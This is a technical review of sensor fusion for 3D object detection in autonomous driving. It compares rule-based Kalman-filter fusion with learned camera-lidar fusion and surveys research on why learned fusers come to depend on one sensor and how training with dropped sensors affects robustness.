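An older comparison shows that object-level fusion can be less accurate than lidar alone when sensor errors do not fit a filter's assumptions. Nobis, Shafiei and colleagues (2021), in *Radar Voxel Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, built a network that combines lidar points, radar points and image colours before detecting cars. They compared it with an object-level system, in which a Kalman filter merged the detections from separate networks. To make the outputs comparable, they also ran the lidar detections and the new network's through a Kalman filter for tracking. The AP for cars in nuScenes was 40.0% for lidar alone, 33.3% for object-level fusion and 47.1% for the new network.

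Adding radar therefore made the object-level system worse than lidar alone. Nobis and colleagues attribute this to a poor radar detector, with an AP of 17.4% on the full validation set compared with 52.2% for lidar, and to radar errors that did not average zero. A Kalman filter treats errors as random scatter around the true value, so more readings should bring the estimate closer to it. If a radar always places a car a metre too near, more readings reduce the filter's estimated uncertainty without correcting the distance. Adding the same flawed radar data to the network raised its AP from 52.2% with lidar alone to 54.2% with both.

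This is weak evidence against written rules in general, because the object-level system matched detections by plain distance and the researchers tested it on only ten randomly chosen scenes. An engineer who knew how poor the radar detections were could have limited their use to refining the velocity of cars the lidar had already found. Nobis and colleagues also report that CenterPoint, a better lidar detector of the time, reached an AP of 87% on a different part of the dataset. That is far above any of their own results, so the choice of detector mattered more than the method of fusion.

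A Kalman filter does very well when its assumptions hold. In *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View*, Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues (2025) added random errors that averaged zero to the true boxes from nuScenes. They set the filter's assumed errors to match, and it achieved precision and recall between 99.5% and 100%. The experiment was designed to separate fusion errors from detection errors, so it provides little evidence of how the filter would perform with real radars, whose errors nobody knows so exactly.

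### Few other like-for-like tests

HiLO appears to be the only driving study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a rule-based fuser and a learned one on the same object lists and then changes the conditions for both. Fadili and colleagues compare their filter only with other ways of merging object lists. *Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and Shen, 2025) combines simulated object lists with camera images, but its baseline is a camera-only network.

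Wei, Liang and Meyer (2025) describe a similar trade-off for tracking in *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models*. They say that methods based on hand-engineered models work across a wide range of situations, while learned methods do better where labelled data are plentiful. Their tracker keeps the statistical framework and uses neural networks to improve the parts of it that are too simple.

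The closest recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, in which cars and roadside poles share lidar data. In *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on recordings from two intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and tested them on a third. A single car's lidar reached a mean average precision of 18.3%. Merging the object lists from all the cars and poles lowered this to 11.1%, while five learned methods that merged features reached 22.5% to 25.5%. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of matching objects between lists.

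As with Nobis and colleagues' radar, merging object lists did worse than using one good source. The learned methods kept a clear lead in an unfamiliar place, but they also had richer data than the list merger, so the lead cannot be credited to learning alone. They also did not transfer well. One scored 38.2% when its training data included the test intersections and averaged 24.2% when it did not. The study does not report this comparison for list merging, whose score might have dropped less.

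Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, changed only the step in a network that combines camera and lidar features. One version averaged them with fixed, equal weights, and another used cross-attention. They tested both on nuScenes data with five kinds of simulated corruption, such as fog on the camera and missing lidar beams, at three severities.

The two methods nearly tied. Averaging kept 76.8% of its clean score, and attention kept 75.4%. Attention had the higher NDS in 11 of the 15 conditions, but its mean across all 15 was only 53.6%, compared with 53.2% for averaging. Averaging did better at all three severities when the camera and lidar were misaligned.

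The experiment suggests that a learned weight at the point where the two sensors' data are combined adds little robustness by itself. However, a fixed average is not a hand-engineered error model, and training had adapted the later layers of the network to it. Those layers can learn to rely more on some features than on others, however the data are combined.

### Whether a second sensor still helps somewhere new

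Other studies test whether a learned fuser keeps its advantage over a detector with one sensor type when conditions change. They show whether the network can still use the extra sensor, but they don't compare learning with written rules.

*DeepFusion* (2022) reports that a network using cross-attention to add camera features to lidar features gained more from the cameras in an unfamiliar city than in the cities where it was trained. Its developers trained it on drives in San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix, then tested it on pedestrians in those cities and in Kirkland, Washington. The score is a version of AP that also accounts for the direction each pedestrian faces. In the familiar cities, adding cameras raised the score from 63.0% to 67.0%, a gain of 4.0 points. The paper gives the gain in Kirkland as 8.0 points, although the scores it lists, 27.6% and 34.6%, differ by 7.0.

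The cameras helped more in the unfamiliar city by either figure. But the fused detector lost almost half its score there, and its lead over lidar grew because its score fell slightly less than lidar's did.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, found the same pattern with newer networks. They trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes in Singapore and tested them in rain, at night and in Boston. CMT, ISFusion and CCF combine lidar and camera, while FSDv2 uses lidar alone. The scores are mAP, in percent:

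| Network | Singapore, clear day | Rain | Night | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDv2 | 59.6 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 28.2 |
| CMT | 61.4 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
| ISFusion | 66.3 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| CCF | 68.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 50.6 |
| CCF, trained on the full nuScenes training set | 73.6 | 72.9 | 46.9 | 73.6 |

CMT led the lidar detector, FSDv2, by 1.8 points in Singapore, but by 12.3 in rain and 13.9 in Boston. The cameras may not account for all of CMT's lead, because FSDv2 differs from the other networks in more than its sensors.

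The bottom row helps separate hard conditions from unfamiliar ones. Restricting CCF's training to clear days in Singapore lowered its score by 28.2 points in rain and 23.0 in Boston, though part of that loss comes from having fewer training scenes. At night its score fell by only 2.7 points. The night scores are low in every row partly because the night scenes contain no buses, trailers or construction vehicles, but Wu and colleagues still average over all ten classes.

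A fusion network trained on daytime scenes can be less accurate at night than a lidar-only version of itself. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier networks on panoptic segmentation, in which a network assigns every lidar point to a class and, where possible, to an individual object. With ordinary training and test data, adding cameras improved the networks' scores by 3.1 to 6.4 points. After training on 630 daytime scenes, the versions with cameras scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions on 15 night scenes.

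The results probably differ from those in *DeepFusion* because darkness degrades the camera images, whereas a new city can make a detector less accurate while its cameras still take good pictures. The three networks had learned by day to use camera features and kept using them at night. UP-Fuse, Mohan and colleagues' own network, estimates how unreliable the image features are and scales them down accordingly. At night it scored 0.1 points higher than its lidar-only version, so the cameras did not reduce its accuracy but added almost nothing.

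## Why learned fusion can come to depend on one sensor

The networks that Mohan and colleagues tested had trouble at night that their daytime scores did not reveal. A fusion network can score well on ordinary data while relying almost entirely on one sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019) explain how in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, using an example simple enough to solve by hand.

### Many weightings with the same score

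Suppose the quantity to estimate, y, depends on three numbers:

y = z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃

The first sensor measures z₁ and z₃, and the second measures z₂ and z₃. Each sensor therefore has some private information, and both supply the shared number z₃. For a camera and a lidar, Kim and Ghosh suggest that colour and depth might be private, while general signs that an object is present might be shared. A linear fuser adds up the readings:

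estimate = (z₁ + g₁z₃) + (z₂ + g₂z₃)

On clean data the estimate is exactly right whenever g₁ and g₂ add up to 10. The table shows what happens when one sensor reads 1 too high in both of its numbers:

| g₁ and g₂ | Error on clean data | Error if the first sensor is wrong | Error if the second sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

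Ordinary training and testing use only clean data, on which the three fusers behave identically. To tell them apart, an engineer has to corrupt the data from one sensor at a time.

Real detectors differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues list two camera-lidar networks with nearly equal mAP on clean nuScenes data, UniTR with 70.2% and CMT with 69.7%. With every lidar point removed, UniTR scores 0.1% and CMT 37.8%. CMT's training sometimes left out one sensor's data.

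The linear example shows that lopsided weights are possible, but not that training will produce them. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution splits the shared coefficient evenly, 5 and 5, so something else must cause a network to learn 1 and 9.

### The worst-single-sensor loss

Kim and Ghosh propose a loss that does distinguish the three fusers. It corrupts each sensor in turn, leaves the others clean, and keeps the largest of the resulting losses:

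L_worst = maxᵢ L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ))

Here xᵢ is sensor i's data, εᵢ is the noise added to it, and f is the fuser. In the linear example, let c₁ and c₂ be the private coefficients, which are both 1 in the table. If each reading has independent noise with variance 1, the expected squared error is c₁² + g₁² when the first sensor is noisy and c₂² + g₂² when the second is. The split of 1 and 9 gives errors of 2 and 82, so its worst-single-sensor loss is 82. The even split gives 26 for both.

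A more common way to make a network robust is to add noise to all the sensors at once during training. Training then minimises the sum of the two errors, c₁² + g₁² + c₂² + g₂². It cannot change the private coefficients without reducing accuracy on clean data, so the sum is smallest at g₁ = g₂ = 5, whatever their values. This even split minimises the worst-single-sensor loss only when the private coefficients are equal.

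Suppose the private coefficients are 1 and 5. The even split then gives errors of 26 and 50, for a worst case of 50. Splitting the shared coefficient into 6.2 and 3.8 instead makes both errors 39.4. The fuser should take less of the shared information from the second sensor because that sensor already supplies private information that the first cannot replace. If the second sensor's private coefficient were 12, the best fuser would take all the shared information from the first.

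Kim and Ghosh tested the idea on a network that uses a camera and a lidar to detect cars in KITTI, an older driving dataset. With ordinary training, average precision (AP) for three-dimensional boxes at medium difficulty was 72.7% on clean data and 41.8% with noise on one sensor, whichever lowered AP more. Training with noise on both sensors raised AP under single-sensor noise to 52.7%, and training on the worst-single-sensor loss raised it to 62.1%. Both methods lowered AP on clean data by about 6 points.

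### How training comes to favour one sensor

A small change to the linear example produces the lopsided split. Suppose the second sensor delivers the shared number at three times the scale, as 3z₃, and training starts with both shared coefficients at zero. Each training step changes a coefficient in proportion to its input, so the second sensor's coefficient grows three times as fast as the first's. Each unit of that coefficient also adds three times as much to the estimate, so the second sensor's contribution grows nine times as fast.

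Training stops when the two contributions add up to 10, with 1 from the first sensor and 9 from the second. The first sensor could have supplied all 10, but its coefficient stops changing once the error reaches zero. Engineers usually rescale their inputs, which removes this cause of the imbalance. A network may still learn faster from one sensor for other reasons, such as lidar measuring distance directly when a camera does not.

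Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that this happens in neural networks generally. Their greedy learner hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest, and then does not learn from the others. They studied classifiers with one branch per input. Each branch makes its own prediction, and small fusion layers pass information between the branches.

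To measure dependence, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training data. The conditional utilization rate is the share of a branch's accuracy that disappears as a result:

u = (accuracy with both inputs − accuracy with one) / accuracy with both inputs

One network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video learned to rely almost entirely on depth. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy when depth was cut off, while the depth branch lost 1% when colour was cut off.

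Wu and colleagues trained 167 such networks to recognise gestures, to recognise objects from front and rear views, or to read digits from a coloured and a grey image. The difference between the two utilization rates averaged about 0.4 for gestures, 0.1 for objects and 0.3 for digits. When they trained networks on two copies of the same input as a control, the difference averaged about zero, because neither copy had a consistent advantage. Some property of the inputs, not just chance, must therefore determine which one a network usually relies on more. A separate measure of how fast each network learned from each input showed much the same pattern, which supports the hypothesis but does not prove that speed is the cause.

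The effect badly hurt accuracy on the digit task, where the researchers deliberately made colour a strong clue to a digit's identity in the training data but a weak one in the test data. A network given only the grey images scored 99%, while one given both the grey and the coloured images scored 45%. On the other two tasks, the networks with both inputs were 1 to 2 points more accurate than the best single-input network, despite the imbalance.

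The input that a network learns fastest may not be the most informative. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that, in image classification, the input learned more slowly is typically the stronger one, and that networks that neglect it can do worse than a network using only that input.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for a simplified network. Each of two inputs has its own single-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs to choose among K classes. Each class has one characteristic feature in each input. Either feature is usually enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples one input's feature is too weak. Training starts from small random weights.

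Early in training, the strength Γ with which an encoder responds to a feature grows roughly as

Γ ← Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant, and q is at least 3. The exponent comes from the shape of the network's activation function near zero, and it means that stronger responses grow disproportionately fast. Suppose q is 3, and the responses to a lidar feature and a camera feature start at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the lidar response reaches 1, the camera response has reached only about 0.1. The network can then classify most training examples from the lidar feature, so little error remains to strengthen the camera response.

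The stronger signal usually wins this race, which is separate for each class, but the random starting values sometimes let the weaker one win. Huang and colleagues show that the trained network's error on new data is close to an average of the two single-input errors, weighted by how often each input wins. If the lidar alone would fail on 1% of examples and the camera alone on 4%, and the lidar wins three quarters of the time, the error is about 1.75%, so adding the camera has made the network worse than lidar alone.

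These theories only partly fit driving networks. Adding cameras improved all of Liang and colleagues' detectors, so the detectors had clearly learned something from the images. The proof also assumes random starting values, but these detectors were pre-trained on single sensors. Both theories concern classifiers, whereas a driving network also has to place boxes around objects. The theories give a plausible reason for a network to underuse a sensor, but nobody has shown that the same process explains the failures of driving networks.

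### What happened when researchers removed a sensor

The first broad measurements for driving came in 2022. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* tested three fusion networks under simulated faults. The scores are mAP on nuScenes, in percent:

| Fault | TransFusion | MVX-Net | PointAugmenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 61.0 | 46.9 |
| No lidar points at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
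| Lidar covers only the front 120 degrees | 20.3 | 17.6 | 13.3 |
| Lidar points missing on about half of the objects | 34.6 | 34.0 | 21.3 |
| All cameras missing except the front one | 64.4 | 17.5 | 31.6 |

Without lidar, none of the networks detected anything, although all six cameras still worked. A network built for cameras alone scored 34.9% on the same scenes.

Partial lidar faults also show this dependence. TransFusion kept 30% of its score when the lidar covered a third of the full circle, 44% when it covered half, and 52% when about half of the objects lost their lidar points. A network that detected objects only where the lidar did would score roughly the same. The cameras could see the other objects but hardly helped TransFusion detect them.

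Losing cameras affected TransFusion much less, lowering its score by only 2.5 points when five of the six were missing. MVX-Net, however, lost more than two thirds of its score. It depended heavily on both sensors, so not every learned fusion model depends on lidar alone.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested fusion networks after removing all lidar points except those in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car. The wedge was kept because every network scored zero with no points at all. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, and TransFusion's fell from 64.5% to 3.4%. With this partial lidar, BEVFusion did far worse than its own camera-only version, which scored 35.6%.

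Replacing all the camera images with black ones lowered BEVFusion's mAP by only 9%, to 62.5%, and TransFusion's by 11%, to 57.6%. But BEVFusion still used the camera images. When Xie and colleagues darkened them instead of blacking them out, its NDS fell from 71.4% to 67.9%, below the 69.3% of a lidar-only version.

These networks are older, but the problem persists. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues retrained three detectors of this family, and all three still scored 0.0% without lidar. *Fusion4CA* (2026) likewise criticises most fusion on a bird's-eye-view grid for relying too much on lidar and gaining little from cameras.

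### How much dependence the sensors justify

A network should lose more when it loses its better sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide a way to estimate how much more. They ran one detector that used only cameras and another that used only lidar on the same nuScenes scenes, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The figures are percentages of objects:

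| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Within 10 metres | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

The first column corresponds roughly to the shared information in Kim and Ghosh's example, and the next two columns to the private information. At close range, either sensor can usually substitute for the other, but beyond 50 metres the cameras detect only about half of what the lidar detects.

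A fuser that found every object that either detector found would find 68.8% of the total. Without the cameras it would lose 8.6 points, or about 13% of its detections, and without the lidar it would lose 22.4 points, or about 33%. The measured mAP of BEVFusion and TransFusion fell by 9% to 11% without cameras and by 89% to 95% with most of the lidar missing. The comparison is rough, because mAP is not a count of objects and Cao and colleagues used a better camera detector than BEVFusion's. Still, the measured drop is close to the overlap-based estimate for missing cameras and nearly three times the estimate for missing lidar.

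### How much of the collapse comes from the design

Xie and colleagues suggest that lidar features come to dominate during training. But they measured only finished networks, and the way engineers connect the sensors can produce the same result.

TransFusion proposes objects from lidar data and then refines them with image features, as *SARFusion* (2026) describes. MVX-Net and PointAugmenting attach image features to individual lidar points. Without lidar points, TransFusion has no proposals to refine, and the other two have nothing to attach image features to. All three would then score zero however much weight they had learned to give the cameras, so their zeros in the 2022 benchmark are weak evidence that training made them depend on lidar. A hand-written rule that used cameras only to confirm lidar detections would fail in the same way.

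Zhang and colleagues' own network allows a more direct test, because it mixes lidar-guided and unguided versions of the image features. With all the lidar points removed, the network scored 0.0% when they forced it to use only the guided version and 31.6% with only the unguided one. The images and trained coefficients were the same both times, so the difference came from whether the network could place the image features correctly on the grid without lidar.

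A score of zero doesn't prove that the weights are unequal, either. In the earlier example of a convolution, the camera and lidar had equal weight, yet neither could produce an output alone. A network can learn to require agreement between two sensors, and then it fails if it loses either one. The evidence that lidar dominates is the difference between the scores without lidar and without cameras, which is large for TransFusion and BEVFusion but not for MVX-Net.

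A network's architecture can also make it less dependent on one sensor. Kim and Ghosh replaced a layer that averaged camera and lidar features with one that learned which features to mix. With no other change in training, average precision rose from 41.8% to 54.0% under noise on whichever sensor's noise reduced precision more, but fell from 72.7% to 67.7% on clean data.

### Total failures and partial ones

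The complete loss of a lidar is the most dramatic fault in these tests, but also the easiest to detect. A simple health monitor would detect it at once, perhaps just by counting the points in each sweep. The car could then switch to a separate camera-only network. For BEVFusion, this would give an mAP of 35.6% instead of zero, which might be enough to pull over safely. Unlike a Kalman filter, which needs no such switch, this approach would require the developer to train a second network and keep it ready.

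Partial failures are harder to handle. When the lidar covered only the front 120 degrees, the version of BEVFusion that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 20.2%, while a camera-only detector scored 32.6%. Using cameras alone would therefore have worked better overall. A monitor that measured coverage could detect this fault, but switching off the whole lidar would discard good data about the road ahead. The best response would be to use both sensors in front and only cameras elsewhere.

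A monitor that counts lidar points could easily miss the fault when a single dark car returns almost none, because the total would change by perhaps a few dozen points out of tens of thousands. The cameras might still show the car clearly. The 2022 benchmark simulated this fault by deleting the points on about half of the objects, which halved TransFusion's score.

Snow can mislead a monitor further, because flakes produce false points that may make up for the missing ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated snow that degraded both sensors, at five levels of severity. The scores are mAP, in percent:

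| Severity | Cameras alone (DETR3D) | Lidar alone (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

BEVFusion's lead over lidar alone shrank from 10.6 points in clear weather to zero at level 3 of the simulated snow, and at level 4 BEVFusion scored 4.9 points lower than lidar alone. The three detectors differ in more than their sensors, so the cameras may not be the only cause of this decline. Switching to cameras when the lidar deteriorates would have lowered the score at every level of snow, although it would have helped with the narrowed field of view.

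## Whether training on failures prepares a fuser for rare conditions

The simplest remedy for dependence on one sensor is to take that sensor away during training. Engineers call this sensor dropout, and papers call it "modality dropout". For each training scene, the software decides at random whether to supply both sensors' data, replace the lidar points with an empty point cloud, or replace the images with black ones. The labels stay the same, so the network has to find the same objects with less data. If half of the scenes keep both sensors and a quarter lose each one, training minimises

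L = 0.5 L_both + 0.25 L_camera + 0.25 L_lidar

where L_camera is the average detection loss with cameras alone and L_lidar is the loss with lidar alone. A network that detects nothing without lidar now has a large loss in a quarter of its training scenes.

Dropout can work badly on its own. When Zhang and colleagues retrained BEVFusion with this mix, its mAP on nuScenes without lidar rose from 0.0% to 12.1%, but its mAP with both sensors fell from 66.9% to 56.1%. Its mAP without cameras also fell, from 56.2% to 44.1%, even though a quarter of the training scenes had no images.

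Essl and colleagues had better results with SB-BEVFusion, which trains on every scene three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. Its mAP was slightly higher than ordinary BEVFusion's with both sensors (67.4% against 66.9%) and much higher with lidar alone (64.5% against 56.4%). Dropout therefore need not reduce accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues' training schedule may explain part of the accuracy they lost.

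When a sensor is missing, SB-BEVFusion skips the fusion step and passes the other sensor's features straight to the layers that detect objects. Another part of the car's software has to report that the sensor is missing. With cameras alone, the network reached 20.0%, up from 1.1%, while UniBEV, an earlier network designed for missing sensors, reached 35%. Essl and colleagues kept the camera encoder fixed during training, so it still produced features it had learned as a supplement to lidar, which may be why the score stayed low.

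### Grace-BEV's second camera pathway

Zhang and colleagues' own network, Grace-BEV (May 2026), produces the two versions of the image features mentioned earlier. "Expert A" uses lidar to place the features on the bird's-eye-view grid. "Expert B" estimates their distances from the images alone, which is harder but gives the network a camera pathway that does not need lidar.

A router mixes the two sets of features. It takes the average and the largest value of each lidar feature across the grid, joins them into a list s, and passes the list through a small network:

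- α = σ(W₂ max(0, W₁ s))
- image features = α × (features from A) + (1 − α) × (features from B)

W₁ and W₂ contain trained coefficients, and σ is the sigmoid function. When lidar points disappear, the averages and maxima change, and the router can shift weight from A to B.

Next, the gating block joins the mixed image features to the lidar features and calculates a gate between 0 and 1 for every feature in every grid cell, based on both sensors' features in and around that cell. The network can therefore reduce the lidar's influence in one area without reducing it in another. All the gates start near 0.5, so training begins with the two sensors weighted about equally.

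Training has three phases:

1. Expert B starts from a finished camera-only detector and trains for one pass through the data without lidar.
2. The router and gating block train for three passes while the image and lidar encoders stay fixed. Half of the samples have both sensors, 25% have only cameras and 25% have only lidar.
3. The whole network trains for three more passes with the same mix, at a hundredth of the previous learning rate.

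The order of training matters a great deal, because the router can't usefully switch to the camera pathway until that pathway can detect objects by itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything at once, Grace-BEV scored 41.6% with both sensors and 4.8% without lidar, compared with 68.3% and 32.8% after training in three phases.

### Results with missing and partial data

The table shows mAP on nuScenes, in percent, for BEVFusion with ordinary training, with dropout alone, and with Grace-BEV added:

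| Condition | BEVFusion | Dropout alone | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |
| Lidar covers only the front 120 degrees | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |
| Lidar points missing on about half of the objects | 34.3 | 22.5 | 59.9 |

Zhang and colleagues also added Grace-BEV to two other detectors that had scored 0.0% without lidar. These then reached 34.2% and 34.7%.

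With no lidar at all, Grace-BEV does hardly better than a separate camera network. The camera-only detector from the first training phase scored 32.6%.

The design is more useful when some lidar data remains. With lidar only in front, Grace-BEV scores 41.1% mAP, higher than both the camera-only detector and ordinary BEVFusion. A fuser that scored 68.3% in the front third of the circle and 32.6% in the rest would average 44.5%, so Grace-BEV comes fairly close to using each sensor where it works. The estimate is rough because objects are not spread evenly around the car and overall mAP is not a simple average of the mAP in each region.

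### A router for each object

Grace-BEV's router chooses one mix for the whole scene. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, which routes each query, a candidate object at a particular position, separately to one of three decoders. The decoders turn queries into detections, one using camera features, another using lidar features, and the third using both. The router selects a decoder based on the features in a small window around the query's position.

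The decoders train first. The router then trains with lidar missing from a third of the samples and cameras from another third. Like RAF's gate, it learns from labels, which here give the correct decoder for each missing sensor.

When the lidar covered only the front 120 degrees, MoME's router sent 62% of the queries to the camera decoder, close to the two thirds of the circle without lidar points. MoME scored 50.6%, compared with 25.7% for a version whose router was not restricted to the local window.

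*SARFusion* (September 2026) has the same three branches and adds a summary of the whole scene, trained to match a written description of conditions such as weather and time of day. The router combines this summary with the features around each query. In tests with both sensors working normally, the summary added only 0.3 points of mAP, and the paper does not separately test the summary's contribution in bad weather.

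SARFusion scored 69.2% in simulated fog. The paper reports a 7.8-point lead over CMT, an earlier network trained with dropout, based on a CMT score of 61.4%. But Park, Kim and colleagues measured CMT at 66.3%. They reported 67.9% for MoME, only 1.3 points below SARFusion.

### The trained fault and more severe versions of it

Engineers can't simulate every failure, so it matters whether training on some faults also helps with others. The benefit may differ for the fault used in training, a more severe version of it, a fault absent from training, and two sensors that deteriorate together.

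The benefit for the trained fault is large but can be very specific. Zhang and colleagues kept both sensors in half of Grace-BEV's training samples and varied which sensor was missing from the other half. The scores are mAP, in percent:

| Samples without lidar | Samples without cameras | Score with both sensors | Score without lidar | Score without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
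| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Every tested version of Grace-BEV had the extra camera pathway, but without examples of lidar loss in training, it scored only 5.2% when the lidar failed. Training only on lidar loss also made camera loss more damaging. Grace-BEV then scored 34.8% without the camera, compared with 56.2% for ordinary BEVFusion, which had never trained with a missing sensor.

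*Neues Konzept zur Entwicklung robuster Multisensorsysteme gegen Störungen der Sensordaten* (Berens, 2025), a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested greater severity directly. It combines lidar and radar points in one network and simulates seven kinds of fault, most of them at four levels of severity. False points did the most damage. When Berens added them to the lidar data, a network without fault training averaged an AP of 0.03 over the four levels, compared with 0.59 on undisturbed data.

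Training with false points at level 2 also improved detection at levels 3 and 4. Disturbing only 10% of the training data raised the average AP to 0.55. Lost or shifted points were harder to compensate for, because training can't restore positions that the data no longer contain. Berens also found that the model could fully compensate for a fault only if training had included that fault.

A milder fault can be worse than a total failure if the network has trained only on the total failure. MoME's detection score was 42.5% with no lidar and 30.5% with a single lidar beam, while CMT's scores were 38.3% and 25.9%. Both networks had trained with an empty point cloud but not with a nearly empty one, which probably explains why they did worse with one beam than with none.

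### Faults absent from training

The only failure in Grace-BEV's training was the complete loss of a sensor, so its results with narrowed lidar coverage and missing points are evidence that the training carries over to other failures. It also stayed ahead of BEVFusion when Zhang and colleagues delayed one sensor by up to three frames or rotated the calibration by up to 5 degrees. At 50 metres, a 5-degree error shifts an object by about 4.4 metres. Such faults matter because the software can combine the sensors' data in the wrong places even when both sensors are working perfectly. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading lidar-camera networks by 5 to 16 points on a measure of scene labelling.

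Other results show much less carry-over. Under five simulated corruptions, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its clean NDS, compared with 74.9% for ordinary BEVFusion. In the most severe test with missing lidar beams, its NDS was 31.9%, hardly better than BEVFusion's 30.5%. MoME was trained with missing cameras, but with simulated mud on the lenses it scored 65.6%, lower than the 67.2% for SparseFusion, which collapses without lidar. The two had almost the same score on clean data.

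In *Robustness Against Unknown Noise for Raw Data Fusing Neural Networks*, Bijelic, Muench and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a network can learn to ignore unfamiliar noise. They trained classifiers that take two image channels as input. In ordinary training, both channels showed a car or both showed background. They added mixed pairs, with a car in one channel and background in the other, and labelled them as cars. The network thus learned a logical OR, classifying a pair as a car if either channel showed one.

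This helps because unfamiliar noise tends to make a car's features resemble background. A network that has learned to detect a car when either channel shows one can still find it in the clean channel, whatever kind of noise affects the other. The table gives median recall, in percent, with one channel disturbed. Neither blur nor pixel noise appeared in training.

| Test | Ordinary training | With mixed pairs |
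|---|---|---|
| Cars, no disturbance | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Cars, blur | 83.5 | 93.0 |
| Cars, pixel noise | 42.7 | 86.2 |
| Pedestrians, blur | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Pedestrians, pixel noise | 46.1 | 92.2 |

The results cover 63 networks for cars and 45 for pedestrians, trained with varied settings, so they do not depend on a single choice of settings. The pedestrian networks combined brightness images with depth images, which is closer to combining different sensors. But the networks only classified cropped pictures, and artificial noise is much simpler than bad weather.

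The researchers also argue that training on one kind of noise does not necessarily help with another, because a network can learn to recognise that particular pattern. Sensor dropout may have the same weakness, since it always replaces a sensor's data with the same blank input, whereas the background images in the mixed pairs varied widely.

A learned OR also has a drawback, because a clean view of an empty road in one channel can no longer rule out a ghost object in the other. The method therefore suits noise that hides objects but not noise that creates them. Bijelic, Muench and colleagues accept this because they were not trying to reduce false alarms.

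Some networks gain robustness from their design without training on failures. The network in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) was trained only on clean nuScenes data. It outperformed its competitors, also trained on clean data, on every type of single-sensor corruption tested. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Mannan and colleagues (2019) also trained their network on clean data. They then validated it in simulation and on real drives in conditions absent from training, which is the most realistic test of carry-over among these studies.

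### When both sensors deteriorate

Bad weather often degrades every sensor at once. When Bijelic, Muench and colleagues disturbed both channels, the networks trained with mixed pairs did no better than the ordinary ones.

Results in simulated weather are more varied. Park, Kim and colleagues compared networks trained with and without sensor dropout. The scores are mAP, in percent:

| Network | Sensor dropout | Fog | Snow | Sun glare |
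|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | no | 54.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepInteraction | no | 54.8 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| CMT | yes | 66.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 |
| MoME | yes | 67.9 | 63.5 | 65.2 |

CMT and MoME did much better than the other two networks in fog, but not in snow or glare. Their lead may come from their design rather than from dropout, since the networks differ in both. MoME's router did not contribute much, because it sent 99% of queries in fog to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94% in clear conditions. The router was trained to respond to missing data, not to the degraded data that fog produces.

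Grace-BEV had no simulated weather in its training either. The next table compares it with BEVFusion at the highest severity of each condition, except for snow, where every detector scored below 3% at the highest level:

| Condition | Cameras alone (DETR3D) | Lidar alone (CenterPoint) | BEVFusion | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
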